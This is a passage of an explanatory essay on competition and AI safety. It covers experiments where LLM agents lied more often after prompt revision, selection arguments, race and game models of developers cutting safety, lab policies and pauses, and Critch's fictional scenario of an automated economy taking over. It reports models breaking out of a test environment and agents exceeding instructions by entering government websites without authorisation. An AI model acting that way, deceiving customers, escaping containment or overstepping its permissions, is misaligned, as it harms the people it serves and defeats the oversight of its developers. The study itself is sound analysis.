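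GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Nobody had told it that it could lie. The other five models changed in the same direction.

All six models lied in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything, and revising seems to have made them lie more often and more persuasively. Ying and colleagues present this as deception emerging through evolution, but the deception came before the revision. A single rewrite is also closer to learning from a mistake than to evolution, since no population competed and no agent copied another. The bidders had no reputation to lose, because the client never found out who had missed the deadline. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, the researchers urged agents to compete honestly. Gemini then won every contract, although it still said something false in about 40%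 of its turns.

Competition can also favor cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) paired up 12 agents in a game where one agent can give away some of its resources and the other receives double that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping what it has. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, average generosity rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and changed little among those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

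All three models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The more lasting finding is how much the outcome depended on how generous the first generation was. Claude agents failed to build cooperation in two of five runs, where the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, and succeeded in the other three, where it gave 50% to 54%. In Flint's terms, the game seems to have two basins of attraction, with a boundary near one half. Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change came from selection, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition to deal with this problem.

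Agents may respond more to real consequences than to how an instruction is worded. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six agents in simulated worlds where they had to earn energy by solving cybersecurity tasks and dropped out when it ran out. Deleting the instruction to survive hardly changed how much the agents helped one another. But when running out of energy had no effect, transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds. Four worlds is a small sample, and in the pricing experiments a few words in the prompt mattered a great deal.

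### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued on general grounds that competition would shape AI systems for the worse. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection operates: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

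Hendrycks's other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, meaning behavior that helps an individual's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs leaves more offspring than one that cares for all cubs, so the killing spreads without any malice. Similarly, suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor instructs its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options, plus some profitable ones that the first must refuse, so other companies will tend to copy the second. Hendrycks concludes that a few developers who build considerate AI systems cannot solve the problem, because less considerate systems will outcompete theirs.

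In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich replied that this argument relies on two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions also describe dog breeding, which has made many breeds meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Blind selection, where nobody chooses who reproduces, usually produces selfishness, but when people do choose, the result depends on what they want. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, since companies decide which ones to develop, copy and release, and new models like GPT-5 don't come from earlier models fighting each other for resources.

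Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication does not guarantee safety. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision could "go feral" and evolve much as Hendrycks fears.

Companies under competitive pressure may not be free to select for the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became far safer while airlines competed hard, because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. They concede that AI has many more uses than an airliner and that its developers understand its inner workings less well than engineers understand an airliner's.

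They are right that selfishness does not follow from Lewontin's conditions alone. The token market met all three conditions, and its agents became brief and wrong but showed no sign of a drive to survive or dominate. But the same experiment shows a weakness in the comparison with domestication, because domestication protects people only from traits that the breeder checks for. A breeder who selected agents for low cost would have unintentionally got inaccurate ones. Airlines could not hide their crashes, but a customer may never learn that a watch case isn't silicone. Hendrycks's agent that avoids getting caught is an extreme case, because the trait that makes it dangerous also keeps it from being noticed.

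The dispute continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warned that AI could evolve much faster than living things. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, this is partly because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. The three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralized human control.

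Boudry responded that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close such a danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoked the precautionary principle, which says that where serious or irreversible damage is possible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to wait for proof, but it does not establish how close the danger is or which measures are cost-effective.

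Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat. Boudry considers evolution a better-founded worry than the more familiar one, that any capable AI will protect itself because survival helps with almost every goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and writes that the self-preservation argument rests on contested assumptions.

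They disagree about where today's systems lie between the breeder and the ecosystem, and there is no agreed way to measure this. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls. The hard cases are probably in the middle. Suppose a company's software automatically retires unprofitable agents and rewrites the prompts of the best ones. The company is nominally a breeder, because it wrote the rule and can turn the software off. But if no employee reads the new prompts, nobody is selecting for honesty or accuracy, and the company is in much the same position as the token market's designers, but without their records of every answer.

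### How strong is the pressure on real products?

The experiments show that competition can change LLM agents in ways nobody asked for, at least under rules researchers chose. They do not show how strong the pressure is on products people use. In the token market, about two of the 20 agents went bankrupt in every round, and each replacement got a prompt derived from a successful agent's prompt. A real company might revise its agents' prompts only a few times a year, test the changes first and hear from customers when quality drops. Other companies may revise prompts much more often, with less testing.

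The links between traits can change too. Accuracy fell in the token market because this model needed to write a lot to calculate well. If it could have done the same sums in 50 tokens, or had a calculator, the market would have selected only weakly against accuracy. So each new generation of models may remove some of these side effects and create others.

To measure the pressure, researchers would need to know which agents companies dropped and why, whose prompts they copied, and how the copies behaved compared with the agents they replaced. Companies that run many agents could collect this information, but none of these studies had access to it.

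## Does competition make AI developers weaken safety, and what would let them stop?

The companies that build AI models also compete, but unlike the agents in the token market, their executives know what they stand to lose. They decide how long to test a model, how much to spend on monitoring it and when to release it. Even so, each may fear that their company would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

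### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

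Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much being reckless can help a team. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a score that depends mostly on skill. If μ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat any fully careful one.

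Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε × *s* × *e* / μ. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

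s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, teams in a two-team race take every precaution, but teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each of the five then has an expected payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.2 if they had all taken every precaution.

Knowledge makes things worse. For the same values of μ and *e*, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

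| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only against other weak teams, so it has less to lose by taking risks. With two teams, one with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while one with 1.8 chooses 0.9. If everyone's capability is public, safety depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a little less than 0.2, and at *e* = 1 it would, because an almost one-in-five chance of success is better than losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3. In general, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*.

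Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the first row of the table, halving enmity cuts the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

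Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams in 2013 were close to that first row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test results with each new model, so they have a fair idea of who is ahead. This complicates the case for more openness in the industry, but in the race model only openness about capabilities increases the danger, not openness about safety precautions.

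The model leaves out much that might restrain a developer, including courts, regulators and customers who leave after an accident. It assumes that precautions always slow development, although in practice an AI system that follows instructions reliably is also easier to sell. It also assumes a single finishing line, after which nothing a loser does matters. The model therefore shows how a race could end in disaster even when every team wants to avoid one, but it doesn't establish whether AI development is such a race.

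### Two games that look alike

Much depends on what a developer would do if it knew its rival was being careful. Two small games show why. In both, two developers choose at the same time whether to be careful or to cut precautions, and the table gives one developer's payoff:

| Game and choice | Rival is careful | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cut | 4 | 2 |
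| Stag hunt: be careful | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: cut | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer scores 1 point more by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore cut safety and score 2 each, though they would score 3 each if neither did. Proof that the rival is careful doesn't help, because a developer facing a careful rival still scores 4 by cutting safety and 3 by being careful.

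In the stag hunt, a developer prefers to be careful if it knows its rival will be, and cuts safety only if it fears the rival will. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* from being careful and 2 + *p* from cutting safety, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. Inspectors can therefore solve the problem without punishing anyone if they can raise each developer's confidence in the other above one half.

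In a prisoner's dilemma, developers will cut safety unless they expect a penalty for it. If inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a developer that cuts safety, the fine times *q* has to be more than 1, the gain from cutting. A fine of 2 therefore works only if inspectors catch more than half the offenders. Retaliation can replace the fine when the game repeats, as it did for the pricing programs that punished undercutting. But if the first company to automate AI research gets a lead nobody can close, there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

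Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody has measured the payoffs, which depend partly on what executives believe. An executive who thinks a careless race could kill everyone is probably in a stag hunt, while one who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous is in a prisoner's dilemma. If only one of two rival executives holds the second view, both will still cut safety, because the other will expect the cut and make one too.

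### What developers have put in writing

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom. But if every developer had such a clause and kept its safeguards only slightly stronger than the weakest developer's, one careless newcomer could still lead the others to weaken theirs.

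Anthropic has loosened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance.

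Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The July version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The change is therefore evidence that the company expected competitive pressure, but only indirect evidence that it had already felt any.

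Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the rewrite. It said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Unclear tests and unattainable security would trouble even a company with no rivals, so competition explains only part of the change. A company that simply wanted to drop an expensive promise could have given the same reasons, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here.

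The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, when testers had previously had several months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. GPT-4 had about six months of testing, and one person who had tested it said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since a week of automated tests may cover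 more than a month of manual tests does and still miss dangerous capabilities that take two months to find.

In July 2026, 1,134 people at the leading AI companies signed an open letter describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. A day later it had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories are in a good position to know about this pressure, but they also have a reason to blame it rather than their own employers' choices.

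### Two pauses in two months

That summer, OpenAI slowed down unilaterally. During a test in July, its models had broken out of their closed environment and into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays".

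OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Days earlier, it had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that this second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

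These events are consistent with the race model, though they rule out a cruder theory in which no company ever slows down alone. In the race model, a leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows, so a company two months ahead can stop for two weeks and still be in front. Stopping to repair its own security also benefited OpenAI, so it wasn't necessarily a sacrifice for the public. Another break-in could have been very expensive, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

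A better test would be a pause that continued even after rivals had overtaken the company. The theory would gain support if a company resumed before meeting its own safety criteria because a rival had released something better. Neither has clearly happened. The need for a second pause a month after the first suggests that the first had not solved the problem, but not that competition cut it short.

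Permanent spending on safety may be more informative than pauses about how strong competition is. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. In November it announced that it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If OpenAI is still paying for these measures after a year in which cheaper rivals have gained on it, that will be better evidence of the strength of competition than the two-week pause in August.

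### Industries that did not race to the bottom

In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt studied how competition had affected the use of AI in aviation, an industry with a longer record than AI development, and found no race to the bottom. Aviation companies had been slow to give AI safety-critical tasks, and strict certification was an important reason. A manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before an aircraft can carry passengers, which is difficult when the software's behavior is hard to predict.

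Hunt's study is good evidence that competition doesn't always lower safety. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, who had no certification comparable to aviation's to pass in 2026. Aviation companies compete under rules that a regulator enforces on all of them, and many AI executives now say they want the same. A leading AI company might also be able to hide a near miss that happened on its own computers.

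Competition has also spread some precautions within the AI industry. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also introduced filters against requests for help with biological weapons. A company could take these steps even if its competitors did not. By contrast, the commitment that Anthropic gave up in 2026 might have required it to stop while others continued.

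### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). These public statements do not show which game the companies are in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also be glad to see everyone slow down, and each would then gain by breaking the agreement.

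A company can go further by committing to precautions on condition that its rivals do the same. Anthropic's policy contains three such commitments. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying development if necessary. If one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development to do so.

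Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is what a sensible player does in a stag hunt, but it applies only if every competitor is careful, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies. Its promise for when it is ahead lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so that promise protects least when the race is closest. The leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues also takes less care when its lead is small.

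Conditional promises can also sustain a bad outcome. If two companies each promise to be careful as long as the other is, both can stay careful indefinitely, but both can also stay careless without breaking their promises. Something besides the promises has to get them to start being careful, such as one company going first or an outsider confirming that both are ready.

### Letting outsiders check

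According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single company would only change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

As a partial remedy, Amodei's September essay proposes that developers give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so that they can watch safety practices from inside. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Such evaluators could tell rivals that a company is keeping its promises without revealing how capable its next system is, which would avoid the problem of too much information in the race model.

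Access alone does not make the evaluators independent. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the arrangement remains voluntary and under company control until the companies make their commitments firm and publish them. Until then, a company could end the arrangement just when the evaluators found something that would cost it money.

Evaluators also need something they can measure. Anthropic found its own danger thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. If a company with full access to its own model cannot decide whether it is dangerous, a rival will not learn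 much more from an inspector. Simpler promises would be easier to check, such as a promise to stop a training run or keep a computer offline.

### Permission to coordinate

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. An agreement among AI developers to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like such a restriction, whatever its purpose. On September 18, less than a week after the chief executives' statements, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. They argue that an illegal agreement to slow down would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself. That is the only kind of slowdown that is plainly legal, but the companies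 say they would lose too much by doing it.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

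An antitrust exemption may not be necessary. One position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate among invited contributors, is that existing law can recognize genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. But a slowdown requires agreements on how fast to release products, which are probably harder to defend than agreements on how to secure a test environment.

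Gomez's objection is serious because an agreement to slow down for safety could also protect the companies from competition. Four companies that agree to slow down will save money on research and worry less about being overtaken. Customers could not easily tell whether a delay was justified by safety or just convenient for the companies. A regulator could ask for evidence that the companies spend the extra time on safety, and could leave smaller developers free to catch up.

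Even a broad antitrust exemption would only let companies make agreements with one another. That could be enough if each company prefers to maintain safety as long as the others do (a stag hunt), because they could then meet, agree on standards and arrange inspections. If each would gain by breaking the agreement whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma), they would also need a penalty for breaking it, which an exemption does not by itself provide.

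### A law that binds them all

A government can impose the penalty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which was law as of December 4. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

These proposals differ in how much they would change competition between developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers could still compete by doing less on safety, up to the point where the government steps in. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which is closer to aircraft certification. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators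 inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

A speed limit would weaken the motive for cutting precautions. In the race model, teams cut precautions to gain speed, so a team already at the limit would gain nothing by cutting more. Teams still below the limit would keep their motive, so a limit alone would not make them careful. Amodei also supports a speed limit, and includes it among five principles for legislation in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without people.

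But limiting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it. Anthropic's attempt to define a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for its own policy shows how hard this is. Its test is whether the rate of progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought before. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. The doubling must also plausibly be due in large part to AI doing the research.

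Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. One difficulty was whether to count cases where progress stayed steady only because AI made up for a slowdown elsewhere, and Anthropic decided not to. A company can change its mind about such cases in a few months, but if a law's definition is wrong, companies might spend years either under a pointless restriction or exploiting a gap in the wording.

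The strongest proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, also faces political and timing problems. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Developers can change their commitments in that time. Anthropic's original commitment was still in force 18 months before Transformer described the draft. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, makes a proposal that could take effect sooner. Developers would document why a training run is safe before continuing it. But unless somebody outside the company reviews the document, the developer will decide for itself when the argument is good enough.

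### The same race between countries

A national law would bind American developers, but the race between the United States and China would continue. That is partly why the White House has been reluctant to slow American companies. Developers might also move some work to countries with laxer rules.

Amodei has proposed a series of agreements with authoritarian governments, from the most to the least feasible. Governments could first ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could then agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder to agree on, and a general slowdown or pause hardest of all. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. In September, Altman also asked the UN Security Council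 for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

The missile treaties are partly encouraging, because the superpowers made them while they still distrusted each other. An AI agreement would be harder to verify, though. Inspectors can count missiles and find large data centers, but they cannot see from outside whether a data center is training a dangerous model or serving customers. If one side breaks an agreement, the only penalties are sanctions, retaliation or a return to the race. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries and companies is "highly unrealistic" at present.

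How much a country can achieve by slowing down alone depends on its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If the work took five years and the lead were one year, the United States would use up its lead with four years of work left.

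If negotiations fail, Lifland proposes proceeding as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Slowing China would lengthen the lead, but it could also make the two countries more hostile to each other. In the race model, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so if both doubled, the leader would be no safer. Amodei may be right that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but a government that believes this will also accept more risk to win.

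Lifland wants the United States to first pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. If China's leaders would rather be careful as long as America is, a pause could persuade them that America is being careful, because it would set back American research. But it would give away part of America's lead if they would rather win whatever America does. American officials would have to decide without knowing which of these China's leaders prefer.

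## Could competition remove people from control of the economy?

The races so far have been between AI developers, or between the countries where they work. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch was more worried about what happens once ordinary companies run on AI. He imagined a "production web", an economy in which machines do almost all the producing and deciding, and people can no longer change its course, although nobody chose to give up control. The scenario is fictional, and though it contains an argument, it isn't evidence that the real economy is moving that way.

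### The production web

In the main version, competing software companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff. Firms that use it heavily outperform their competitors, so the rest adopt it too, some reluctantly. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly everyone at the leading firms, and the workers leave with generous payoffs.

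The automated firms come to trade mostly with one another, and speed alone could explain why. Suppose a contract takes ten rounds of offers. An automated firm answers in a minute, while a firm that needs a person's approval takes a day. Two automated firms finish in about 20 minutes, but an automated firm dealing with the slower one needs ten days. In Critch's story, automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with robotic factories until the group needs nothing from any outside firm.

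Meanwhile, human checks fall behind. Banks are too slow for the automated firms, which switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose their paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts do little, because American antitrust policy focuses mainly on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need to survive.

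Critch also describes variants of this scenario. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries must follow or lose significance. Citizens ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war. In a fast variant, negotiating programs strike deals with almost every major company within 150 days and keep the public happy with free houses.

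The variants are meant to show that the ending does not depend on who takes which step. If the pressure to produce faster is strong enough, a rule that keeps banks in human hands will not prevent that ending, because firms will find another way to pay one another. Critch concludes that we can predict some features of the future, such as machines replacing people, without knowing the order of events.

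Critch wrote every variant himself and gave them all the same ending, so they illustrate his claim that the outcome is robust but don't test it. A harder case for his argument would be a large trading bloc of the strict countries that refuses goods from unsupervised firms. He also assumes in the stories that firms cannot stay inefficient for long, which one of his admirers doubted.

In 2016 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described an earlier version of this idea. In his "ascended economy", companies deal only with one another, need no people, and slowly lose their connection to what people value. Critch added the claim that the participants are interchangeable.

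### Where would the resources go?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, raised the best-known objection in the discussion under Critch's post. He asked how firms' resources could end up being used in ways that harm their owners if each firm's AI serves those owners. A faithful AI would automate, trade and invest as fast as any other. It would also hand over the profits when asked and warn the board if the company were heading for disaster. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other firms work to build factories.

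Christiano also argued that people who spend more on human needs would lose ground to competitors only slowly, because that spending takes a small share of their income. Suppose the average owner saves 99% of income, and a group that spends more on human needs saves 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the group's wealth will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, so its share of the economy will have fallen by about a third. Christiano's rough estimate was a half, but even that is a small loss over so much growth, and ordinary taxes can easily have a larger effect.

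Critch replied that the trouble starts when boards give up their checks on the AI running the company. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to make sure it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. AI developers have since run into the same obstacle in trying to slow down together.

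Economists would call the problem an externality, meaning harm that falls on people outside the decision. Suppose there are 100 firms, and dropping human review earns a firm's owners 5 but does 10 of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 100 firms, so that each firm's owners lose 0.1. If only one firm drops review, its owners gain 4.9 overall. If all 100 do, each firm's owners gain 5 and lose 10. An AI that faithfully serves one firm's owners could therefore recommend a step that leaves all owners worse off if every firm takes it. That answers Christiano's question in principle, but the same AI would also tell its owners that an agreement among the firms to keep human review would leave each firm's owners 5 better off than if every firm dropped it.

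Critch also objected to treating AI systems as either aligned with their owners or not. Suppose each decision an AI makes preserves 99.99% of what its owners want. If the losses compound, only about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions. This calculation assumes that the errors all push in the same direction and that nobody corrects them.

Christiano was not persuaded. He thinks an AI that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a standard case of misalignment, which researchers should fix directly. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as misalignment. Another participant suggested it would be more useful to ask how much work a check takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a board that skips it is giving in to competition, but if a check takes about as much effort as training the system did, the main problem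 is that nobody knows how to make the AI reliable.

Carl Shulman added that the leading powers control a large part of the world's economy and an even larger part of its AI industry, and that they have regulated companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. He argued that with honest AI advisers, they would learn of the danger in time and be able to act. Critch was less confident. In 2021, he gave personal estimates of at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance that a single system or group would take over the world.

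The objection considerably weakens the production web scenario. Competition among firms with faithful AI can produce results that all their owners dislike, but it is hard to see why the owners would accept those results until they died. For the full story to happen, either the AI must also serve its owners imperfectly in ways they fail to notice, or governments must be unable to agree even when they know what is at stake. Christiano's own *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) resembles Critch's in many ways, but it is set in a world where alignment has turned out to be hard.

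### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a broader argument that does not depend on firms wanting to produce as much as possible. It runs in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but not automatically.
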